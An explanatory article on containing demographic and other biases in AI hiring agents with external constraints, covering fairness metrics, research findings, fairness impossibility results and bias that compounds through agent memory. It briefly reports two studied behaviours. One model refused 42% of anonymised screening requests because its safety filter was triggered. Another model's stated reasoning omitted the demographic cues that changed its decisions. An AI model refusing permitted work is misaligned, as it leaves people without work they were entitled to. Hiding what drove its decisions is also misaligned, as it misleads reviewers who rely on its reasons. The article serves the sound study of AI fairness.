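# Containing bias in AI agents through external constraints

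## What does it mean to contain an AI agent's bias?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory or other software, so that its outputs lead to actions. These agents screen job applicants, recommend credit decisions and sort patients by urgency. They carry into this work the patterns the model learned from human text, including associations between a person's name and a suitable job. Developers can try to train those associations out of the model. They can also contain the bias by leaving the model as it is and building limits around it, called external constraints. For example, they can hide part of an application from the agent, let a fixed rule make the decision, or require a person's approval before certain actions.

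The word "bias" has two meanings here, and they come apart in practice. It can mean that outputs depend systematically on a feature that should not matter to the decision, such as a name. It can also mean a systematic disparity between groups, whatever the cause. (Engineers have a neutral use as well, in which bias is any pattern a model has learned. In that sense, as Bouchard, in *How to Control Bias in AI Agents*, points out, a model without bias would have learned nothing.)

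A version of Bouchard's example, a hiring agent, illustrates the whole subject. An employer's agent reads applications, writes a short summary of each, ranks the candidates, and then sends invitations to those at the top and rejections to everyone else. Similar products exist. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, cites LinkedIn's 2025 announcement that it was launching Hiring Assistant, its first AI agent for recruiters, globally in English. A recruiter can edit or ignore a slanted summary from a chatbot, but the agent uses the same summary to rank the candidate and then sends an email based on the ranking.

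### Model, output and effect

A bias in the model, a biased output and a harmful effect on someone are three different things, and each can occur without the next. A model may associate a certain hobby with men but never process a job application where that matters. Its output is biased if it gives two applications 78 and 74 points only because the names differ. Both candidates still get an interview if the employer invites everyone who scores above 60, but only one does if the cutoff is 76.

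*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, calls this sort of mismatch "masking": one level of a system looks even-handed and another does not. The mismatch can also run the other way. A model can assign almost the same probability to "yes" and "no" for every group and still produce different decisions once software turns those probabilities into one answer.

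Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) measured how much bias in a model's output can differ from bias in its effects in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* They had ten language models score résumés in pools of eight candidates, one from each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and gave the available places to the top scorers. Then they checked whether common measures of bias in the scores predicted the gaps in selection rates between groups. The difference between groups' average scores, probably the most natural measure, had a correlation of only 0.13 with those gaps. A measure based on ranking had a correlation of 0.86. It takes every pair made up of one candidate from each group and counts how often the model ranks one group's candidate higher, minus how often it does the reverse.

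Two groups can have the same average score but different chances of being selected. If three candidates from one group score 95, 50 and 50, and three from another score 65 each, both groups average 65, but a single vacancy always goes to the first group. Résumé scores in the experiment were similarly lopsided, with extreme outliers. Essay scores were better balanced, and the average gap predicted outcomes well, with a correlation of 0.89. The ten models are old and mostly small, but the arithmetic of picking a few people from the top of a list is the same for newer models.

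Containing an AI agent's bias means keeping its biased outputs from causing harm, whether or not anyone also changes the model. Containment deals mainly with what Cyberey and colleagues call harms of allocation, such as the loss of a job or a loan, rather than harms of representation, such as stereotyping or misdescription. Hiding information from the model works earlier, before the output. The model is still biased, but its input lacks the feature that would trigger the bias.

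An external constraint is a rule, mechanism or review step outside the model that limits what the model sees, decides or does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, describes external guardrails as enforcing safe behaviour while the agent runs, independently of the underlying model. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions, bases its guarantees on the software that enforces the rules, without assuming that the model is correct or well aligned. A program that deletes a candidate's sex from an application before the model receives it is therefore an external constraint, but a prompt telling the model to disregard the candidate's sex is not, because it works only if the model complies.

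Both of those papers are about safety in general, where a forbidden action, such as trying to delete a database, is often easy to recognise. Bias is harder to recognise, since a rejection email sent because of an applicant's name looks the same as one sent because of missing experience. Anyone who wants to contain bias therefore first needs a way to detect it.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and the agent advances 100 from group A and 75 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 15%. The demographic parity gap is the difference between them, 5 percentage points. The selection ratio is group B's rate divided by group A's, 15/20 = 0.75.

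The two figures measure slightly different things. If the agent had advanced 90% of group A and 85% of group B, the gap would still be 5 points, but the ratio would be 0.94. The same gap lowers the ratio more when places are scarce.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on employment discrimination, provides a common reference point for the ratio. Its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024) generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B falls below that threshold, since it would need 80 people advanced, a rate of 16%, to meet it. The rule is a warning sign, though. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If 20 people had applied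 from each group and 4 and 3 had advanced, the ratio would again be 0.75, but the difference would be one person. With 500 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more about 4% of the time.

The four-fifths rule is still a convenient yardstick, but its legal standing is now shaky. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent) are unconstitutional. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts. The National Law Review described an agenda with a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Constangy's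 *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis from an employment law firm, points out that Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into statute in 1991, so claims, and the selection statistics behind them, would outlast the guidelines.

Unlike the previous two figures, the equal opportunity gap accounts for who could do the job. It is the same difference in rates, calculated only among qualified applicants. If 100 applicants in group A and 75 in group B are qualified, and the agent advances 80 and 60 of them, both rates are 80% and the equal opportunity gap is zero, while the parity gap is still 5 points. Because measures of fairness can conflict, an employer has to choose which one a constraint should serve. The equal opportunity gap is harder to calculate, since an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

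### Measuring dependence on a single feature

To measure the flip rate, testers copy an application, change only an irrelevant feature such as the name, and give both versions to the agent separately. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. If it changes in 12 of 200 pairs, the flip rate is 6%.

The flip rate and the parity gap can lead to different conclusions about an agent's bias. If 7 of the 12 changes favour the name from group A and 5 favour the name from group B, the two groups' rates differ by only one point, even though the name decided the outcome of 12 applications. Conversely, an agent that never uses names has a flip rate of zero for names, but it can still produce the full 5-point gap by relying on a proxy, a permitted feature such as a postcode that carries information about a person's group.

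Some flips have nothing to do with the name, because a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. If an agent advances a borderline candidate on one run in ten, whatever the name, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Testers who try six names and count any disagreement among them will see one in 47% of cases, even without bias. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across the six names they use for each profile with the difference between two identical runs. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and read it as a substantial disparity, but later caught the mistake. For six groups, the expected ratio from random variation alone is about 2.25. A fair baseline must use as many runs as there are names.

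After accounting for noise, the effects of names on recent models tend to be small, and they do not always favour white or male applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with paired applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, had a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names, in line with field experiments on human employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. Morla and colleagues tested four models and likewise found that white male names scored lowest in the hiring tests where any effect remained after statistical correction.

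A gap of three percentage points is smaller than the one in the worked example, but among 10,000 applicants it amounts to 300 decisions. Because some of these models reverse the historical direction of bias, an employer that built in a fixed correction for that direction would make matters worse with them. The correction has to rest on measurements of the model in use. Names also signal social class as well as race, as Morla and colleagues confirmed for the names in their study, so a flip is a response to everything the name signals.

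### Biases of wording, order and prestige

The definition of bias covers more than race and sex, though these get most of the attention and special legal protection. An agent that picks candidates by the phrasing of their résumés is also biased, because it bases its choice on something irrelevant.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated a screening process in which each candidate had two summaries, one written by a human and one by the model that did the judging. An impartial judge would have split the interview places evenly between the two versions. Averaged over three models, candidates with the judging model's summary were between 23% and 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. These effects are much larger than the ones for names, although those came from a different test. They could also create a group disparity if members of one group used that model more when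 writing their applications.

The order of options can also bias a model's choice. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) moved the résumé that best matched a job up and down a list of candidates. A small model without special training did well when the match came first and markedly worse when it came last, and a large commercial model's results also fluctuated. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), where some decisions had 160 or more options, models increasingly chose options near the top as the list grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly.

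The two studies differ on the mechanism. The hiring study attributed much of one trained model's success with first-placed résumés to a preference for the label "A", which the first résumé always carried. *Overwhelmed by Choice* reversed the numbering of the options and concluded that their order was mainly responsible. An employer that scrambled only the labels would address the label preference but not the effect of order.

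Prestige is hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose two applicants describe the same work, one at a famous company and one at an obscure firm. Whether the company's name is relevant depends on what the employer thinks it reveals, which statistics can't determine. Bouchard advises that intended preferences are acceptable as long as they are explicit, tested and monitored. Somebody therefore has to write down which features may count before anyone can build a constraint that excludes the others.

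### Where a constraint can stand

Bouchard lists several things that the builder of an agent controls, no matter who trained the model: the data the agent can reach, the tools it can call, the metrics it optimises, the checks before it acts, and the point at which a human takes over. The builder of the hiring agent could constrain it in five places.

| Place | Example in the hiring agent | What it judges |
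|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Software deletes names and photographs before the model reads an application | One application |
| How the agent reaches a decision | The model only extracts facts, and a fixed rule turns them into a score | One application |
| Which actions it may take | The agent can send invitations but can only draft rejections | One action |
| Totals over many decisions | A controller compares the groups' rates and overrides some decisions when the gap grows too wide | A series |
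| Review before or after the action | A recruiter or a second model checks a ranking, or audits last month's rejections | Either |

*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) illustrates how review before an action might work. A recruiter asks for a ranking of candidates for a software engineering job. The system classifies the task as fairness-critical and turns on guard agents, which inspect the intermediate ranking and find that sensitive attributes may have influenced it. The system then stops and hands the case to the recruiter, who makes the selection. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that guard agents catch such rankings reliably. The design also leaves the guards off for descriptive tasks, such as reports about employees. This saves effort, but it assumes the descriptions are unbiased, and *Bias in the Tails* links unstable hiring decisions to how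 résumé summaries frame candidates with different names.

A reviewer who checks a ranking before the rejections go out can prevent harm to a candidate, but has only that one ranking to examine. An auditor can compare hundreds of decisions a month later, when it is too late to help the people affected.

That difference matters because a single case cannot reveal a group disparity. In the worked example, the agent rejected 425 people from group B. At group A's rate, 25 of them would have advanced. Examining one rejection cannot show whether it is among the 25, and every one of the 425 may have a defensible reason. A constraint on the parity gap therefore has to keep a running count, as the controllers known as fairness shields do, and this requires data on each applicant's group. That requirement is in tension with hiding the same information from the model. The usual solution is to store it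 separately, where the monitor can read it but the model cannot. The EEOC's guidelines similarly call for employers to keep records of selection by race and sex, with safeguards against improper use.

A constraint on totals has the opposite weakness, because it can miss biases that cancel out. Under what the guidelines call the "bottom line", enforcement agencies usually leave the individual steps of a selection process alone if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. If the hiring agent's summaries undersell group B and its ranking step favours group B by about as much, the totals come out level. Some applicants from each group will still have lost an interview because of their names, and only a test that compares matched applications would detect this.

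## Why not simply make the model unbiased?

External constraints leave the model's bias in place, and there is a strong case for removing it instead. A developer that corrects a model corrects it for every employer, lender and hospital that uses it, including those that would never build constraints. An external constraint also covers only what its designers thought of. If they delete names, the model may still infer an applicant's race from a college or club, whereas a model that gave no weight to race would ignore those clues too.

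### How much bias is left?

In simple tests, recent models show little bias based on names. One careful example is AgentFairBench, for which Morla and colleagues wrote synthetic profiles with no demographic content and gave each one six names in turn, signalling a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In hiring, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approved or refused a loan and picked one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5. They sent each version to the model in a separate call, so it could not compare them.

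The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. Three of the four models were Anthropic's (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable), and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. The researchers prompted for decisions in up to five ways: directly, with longer instructions, after step-by-step reasoning, after an imagined debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or with the option of requesting more information. These conditions imitate parts of an agent, but each was a single model call, with no tools run and no step feeding into another. The results therefore can't show how bias behaves in a working multi-step agent.

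The team's earlier draft mistakenly compared the spread over six names with the difference between two runs. The mistake is easy to reproduce with dice. On average, two dice differ by 1.9, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1, because more throws give more chances of an extreme one. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations over six draws and 1.13 over two, so noise alone would make the spread over six names about 2.25 times the difference between two runs. With three groups the factor would be 1.5, and with ten it would be 2.73.

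Correcting the baseline to six runs reduced the number of test results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose results vary so little between runs that there is almost no noise to divide by.

A spread can also miss a small but consistent effect. If a certain kind of name lowers a candidate's score by two points on every profile while chance moves scores by ten, the spread hardly changes, but the same group keeps coming last. To detect such effects, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced differences between group averages as large as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, four remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. All four were the hiring results mentioned earlier, in which white male names scored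 lowest.

These effects were small. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and scores varied less than a third as much between groups as between identical runs. The difference affected decisions in one case. When Claude Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 24 of 48 applications with white male names (50%) and 31 of 48 with Black female names (65%). The resulting selection ratio of 0.77 is below the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is only seven applications.

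The order of the groups held up on a second set of hiring profiles, but Morla and colleagues consider it the finding most likely to fail replication. They used only five first names per group, so they can't separate the effect of a group from the effects of particular names. The hiring tests had a 98% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations of the noise) but only a 66% chance of detecting a moderate one (0.5). Most of these models therefore probably have no large name bias on profiles like these, but the tests could have missed moderate biases.

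Anthropic's own figures look better still. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't include enough information to tell. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" to 100% of such questions. When the text did include the answer, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5.

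The benchmark also has a bias score, which is positive if errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.03% on ambiguous questions and −0.91% on unambiguous ones. The negative figure means the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

This is weak evidence about a hiring agent. Every question in the benchmark has a correct answer, and a model can learn to say "unknown" when it isn't given enough information. An agent that must choose between two good candidates can't answer "unknown".

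### What happens when the prompt is realistic

Simple tests can make a model look less biased than it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from two earlier hiring tests in which telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove its bias. They confirmed this result with four such instructions, including one from the earlier tests. With bare prompts, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates were close to zero.

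Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model with public weights, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a racial gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones. Similar, generally smaller gaps favoured women.

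Small changes to the prompt could remove the bias or restore it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's description of its culture caused the gap, but removing those statements did not eliminate it. An employer could test its prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence about high standards.

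The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning. This is a problem for containment too, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's stated reasons would find nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the model scenarios labelled by race and sex and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's internal state varies with race, for example. They then took the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b. When the model later reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation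 v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u has length one, and v·u measures how far v extends along u. If white candidates average 3 on this scale and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate to 2 and keeps the components of v perpendicular to u unchanged.

The researchers tested the edit on four models with public weights. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them, even though the directions came from a separate set of synthetic scenarios. It also worked on indirect clues. The unedited models favoured applicants in alumni networks from Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. An edit built from names removed most of that preference, which deleting the names could not have done. The loss of general ability varied. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points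 for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

This is the strongest evidence for fixing the model, since the edit kept working in settings where instructions failed. But the experiments compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and the edit can neutralise only a feature whose direction someone has found. It wasn't designed to remove a preference for the first résumé in a list or for résumés written in the model's own style. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions used in real screening.

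More recent work supports the finding about instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the name and not to infer gender from it. Overall this made no meaningful difference, though the gap shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o and grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

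Removing the names worked far better and eliminated nearly the whole effect. But the placeholder that replaced each name triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests.

### The case for containment

Most employers can't edit the model they use. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model or editing its internal representations requires direct access to its weights, which customers who use Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini over the internet don't have. These customers can either wait for the developer to change the model or constrain the agent themselves.

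The developer doesn't know where the model will be used. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a set of policy recommendations, warns that little is known about how development choices affect fairness in later use. Those who deploy a system are closer to the people it affects and know what is relevant to the decision. Age should rarely matter in hiring, but it often matters in medical triage, so a developer that removed the influence of age everywhere would make the triage agent worse.

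Some preferences have no neutral setting that a developer could choose for everyone. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in twelve languages to agree or disagree with mirrored statements about work. All ten favoured female managers, older workers, remote work and the four-day week. The researchers call such a preference a bias only if there is an outside standard to judge it by. Equal-employment rules provide one for sex and age, but no comparable standard exists for remote work, on which employers reasonably disagree.

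Guey and colleagues also write that bias is widely regarded as inevitable in models that learn from human language, so the task is to measure and manage it. That view is too pessimistic about any single bias, given how well the internal edit worked. It is more convincing for a model's biases as a whole, because developers can work on the biases they know about, but a general-purpose model has many others that nobody has looked for.

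A repaired model is also hard to certify. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, concludes that measuring a model's underlying biases takes many probes from different perspectives, including questions the model may rarely encounter. Karvonen and Marks's results show why, since finding no bias with one prompt was little evidence that there would be none with the next. An employer can more easily check that a program deletes the name field from every application, and the program will keep doing so when the employer changes the prompt or replaces the model. The guarantee covers only the name, but the employer can verify it without understanding the model.

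An employer can use both approaches. A less biased model leaves fewer errors for the constraints to catch, and the college example shows that a simple constraint would miss some of those errors. It makes sense to start with the least biased model available and still constrain it, because nobody can yet show that a model will stay unbiased in settings where it hasn't been tested.

### Why an unbiased model can still produce unequal results

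Even if developers removed all influence of race and sex on the model, the agent could still treat groups unequally by some reasonable measure.

Suppose an agent screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. The only useful information it has about each applicant is whether they passed a skills test. In both groups, 80% of those who passed and 20% of those who failed can do the job. Fifty people passed in group A and 20 in group B. The agent advances everyone who passed and rejects everyone else.

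| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and advanced | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 20, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Failed and rejected | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 80, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Qualified people who advance | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unqualified people who advance | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The test is calibrated, meaning that people with the same result are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they are in. The agent never uses anyone's group, so its flip rate is zero. Yet a qualified person has an 80% chance of advancing in group A and a 50% chance in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points.

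The cause is a difference in base rates, the share of each group that is qualified: 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the equation that connects the quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this example, p is the base rate and PPV is the qualified share of the people whom the agent advances. FNR is the share of qualified people whom the agent rejects, and FPR is the share of unqualified people whom it advances. The equation gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6% for group B. If an employer requires the same PPV and FNR for both groups, only the first factor can differ, so different base rates lead to different FPRs as long as the agent advances some unqualified people.

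*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. It considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted property, such as being qualified, and equal average scores across groups for people who lack it. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Better information can therefore ease the conflict, but can't eliminate it while predictions are imperfect and base rates differ.

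Both papers address a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that met Northpointe's criterion had to have at least one error rate that differed between the groups.

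Base rates also depend on how people measure the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which reflects where the police make arrests as well as who commits crimes. An employer that defines "qualified" by past managers' ratings builds those managers' biases into the base rate. A model could predict the ratings perfectly and still reproduce all their biases.

External constraints don't remove these limits. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds for any method of assigning scores, whether an algorithm or a group of people does it, and Chouldechova's equation holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions. Both therefore still apply when an agent is combined with fixed rules, a controller and a human reviewer.

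Suppose a controller can reduce the disparity in the example by also advancing some of the 80 people in group B who failed the test, chosen at random. The number it needs to advance depends on what the employer wants to equalise.

| What should be equal in both groups | Extra people advanced from group B | Share of group B's advanced applicants who are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| The share of advanced people who are qualified | 0 | 80% |
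| An unqualified person's chance of advancing | 12 | 58% |
| The selection rate | 30 | 44% |
| A qualified person's chance of advancing | 48 | 38% |

In the last row, qualified people in both groups have the same 80% chance of advancing, but 62% of group B's unqualified applicants now advance, compared with 20% of group A's. The employer could instead close the same gap by rejecting about 19 of the people in group A who passed, but about 15 of those 19 would be qualified.

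A controller can meet any of these targets once someone specifies which one, but the data can't determine which is right. The EEOC's guidelines are based on selection rates, the third row. An employer worried about overlooking capable people would choose the fourth, and one that wants an invitation to mean the same thing for every candidate would choose the first.

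## How does a small bias grow as an agent works?

The agent in the last example made a single decision about each applicant. When an agent works in several steps, small disparities at each step can add up to a large one.

Suppose a hiring process has four stages, and each passes 50% of the remaining candidates from group A and 45% of those from group B.

| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Selection ratio | Parity gap |
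|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 25% | 20.3% | 0.81 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9.1% | 0.73 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 6.25% | 4.1% | 0.66 | 2.1 points |

Every stage has a selection ratio of 0.9 and passes the four-fifths test, but the process as a whole fails it from the third stage on. Out of 10,000 applicants from each group, 625 from group A and 410 from group B reach the end. For the whole process to pass, each of the four stages would need a ratio of about 0.946. The parity gap shrinks, however, because so few people from either group are left, so an employer that monitored only the gap would think the process was getting fairer.

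The ratios multiply like this only if the employer measures each stage on the people who reach it. Testing each stage on the full pool of applicants can give the wrong answer. If all four stages mark candidates down for the same career break, the first stage removes most of the people affected, the later stages pass both groups at nearly equal rates, and the final ratio stays close to 0.9.

### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

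Every stage in the four-stage example is slightly biased, but a system can be unfair even if each part is fair on its own. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves this using a definition of fairness under which two people's chances of a favourable decision may differ only as much as the people differ in what matters for the task. For practically any two tasks, there are decision rules that meet this definition separately but violate it once the tasks compete for the same people.

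The main example is online advertising. Two advertisers compete for one space on a web page, one offering a job and the other selling household goods. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them with a probability of, say, 0.8. The first visitor is much more likely to buy household goods, so the household-goods advertiser bids for the first with a probability of 0.5 and for the second with a probability of 0.1. Both advertisers are fair by the standards of their own task. But if the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first visitor sees the job advert with a probability of (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 40%, and the second with a probability of (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72%.

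The theorem holds for any tie-breaking rule. One remedy is to choose at random, before either advertiser considers the visitor, which of them may bid. With even odds, both visitors would see the job advert 40% of the time. This is fair, but fewer people see the advert. A hiring agent that fills two vacancies from the same pool runs into the same problem if it can put each candidate forward only once.

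Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker that observed this effect in live advertising. Ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the attention of certain groups. That system was an auction, though, with no language-model agent. The agent experiments in the rest of this section are all simulations that use invented applicants or existing datasets. They can show that a bias can grow in a certain way, but not how often it does so in deployed products.

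Combining decisions can also reduce the effect of a bias. Suppose a candidate from group A has a 50% chance with each of five employers, and a candidate from group B has a 45% chance. If the employers decide independently, 97% of group A and 95% of group B get at least one offer, a ratio of 0.98. If all five use models that make identical decisions, the figures stay at 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared the hiring choices of models from ten providers and found correlated biases that would exclude some groups across employers more than others. Some of these biases may come from training meant to improve the models. After that training, models were better at choosing applicants for their skills and experience but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers.

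### Memory

Many agents save notes from earlier sessions and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the resulting "memory bias" with the example of an agent that infers once that a person is "likely low income", stores the guess, and treats it as a fact from then on. The person can't correct the mistake by asking to see the official records, because it was never in them.

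Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated a recruitment agent with memory, running on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. They created 1,000 recruiters and gave them past shortlists that roughly followed the sex ratio of each profession. The agent summarised a recruiter's history, used it to write a search query and a job description, retrieved the 20 best-matching candidates, and re-ranked them. The researchers then estimated how much of a recruiter's attention would go to men, giving more weight to candidates near the top of the list.

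In the cleanest test, the agent received ten men and ten women and used its memory only to rank them. Before the ranking, men had 52% or 53% of the attention. Afterwards, they had 58% if the recruiter had previously picked men and 40% if the recruiter had previously picked women.

The differences were larger when memory also shaped the search. Men then got 69% of the attention when the recruiter had picked men and 21% when the recruiter had picked women. Memory accounts for only part of this difference, since recruiters who had picked men were more often hiring in professions with many men. Even a search without memory gave men 83% of the attention for the first group of recruiters and 61% for the second. But re-ranking widened the difference from 35 points after the search to 48. Removing explicit signs of sex from the memories and biographies cut the difference to 16 points, and re-ranking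 no longer widened it.

The agent wrote a preference for one sex into 60.5% of its search instructions. A reviewer who checks only the final ranking would therefore never see the candidates the search had already left out. The usual measures of quality might not reveal the bias either. Gharat and colleagues found that memory made the agent's suggestions more "useful", but they defined usefulness as similarity to the people the recruiter had shortlisted before, so an agent can score higher by repeating a bias.

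Prejudice can also enter memory through conversations about other subjects. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, connected six models to three memory systems and ran 100 rounds of ordinary questions. They rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, such as blaming a setback on a colleague's background. Every 20 rounds, they asked the model to score people who differed only in characteristics such as race, age or income. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

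GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, but several models with public weights drifted. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 points after 80 rounds with one memory system and by 1.72 with another. For two groups, a 5.65-point rise would widen the gap between their averages by about 11 points. The small Llama 3.2 3B drifted less than larger models with public weights, possibly because it was worse at using information in its prompt.

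When the researchers planted a single type of prejudice, it often affected other types too, and 70% of those effects were increases. For instance, remarks that treated poverty as a sign of unreliability often went along with lower scores for racial minorities. Prejudice about age was an exception. It tended to reduce the other biases while making the model much harsher on older people. Bias grew roughly half as much when a separate model labelled suspect memories before the agent used them, as long as the labelling model was capable. This supports the idea that the memories caused the growth.

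These users made prejudiced remarks far more often than most real ones would, so the size of the drift is a poor guide to normal use. But memories that aren't about a group can also distort decisions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven leading models in 105 scenarios and found that stored traits, such as a user's impatience or concern about costs, affected how the agent used tools when those traits were irrelevant. *Recalling Too Well* found that, on scientific questions, three memory systems gave answers that deferred to the user's beliefs two to four times as often as a plain chat history did. *Memories That Discriminate*, which studies hiring agents, warns that a model's guardrails may miss a biased reading of a memory if the text contains no openly stereotypical phrases.

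### Summaries passed to the next step

Even an agent without long-term memory uses the output of one step as input to the next. *Bias in the Tails* traced this process using 982,656 résumé summaries written by four older models. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth judging the candidate's fit for the job. The same résumé appeared under eight different names.

The facts stayed largely the same, but the judgement sometimes changed greatly. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that a candidate with an Asian female name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same candidate had a Black male name, Llama listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The second version presents a record of responsibility rather than an ability.

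To see if the wording mattered, the researchers had two models score candidates from 1 to 10 and counted how often the same candidate's scores under two different names fell on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6.

| What the judging model read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

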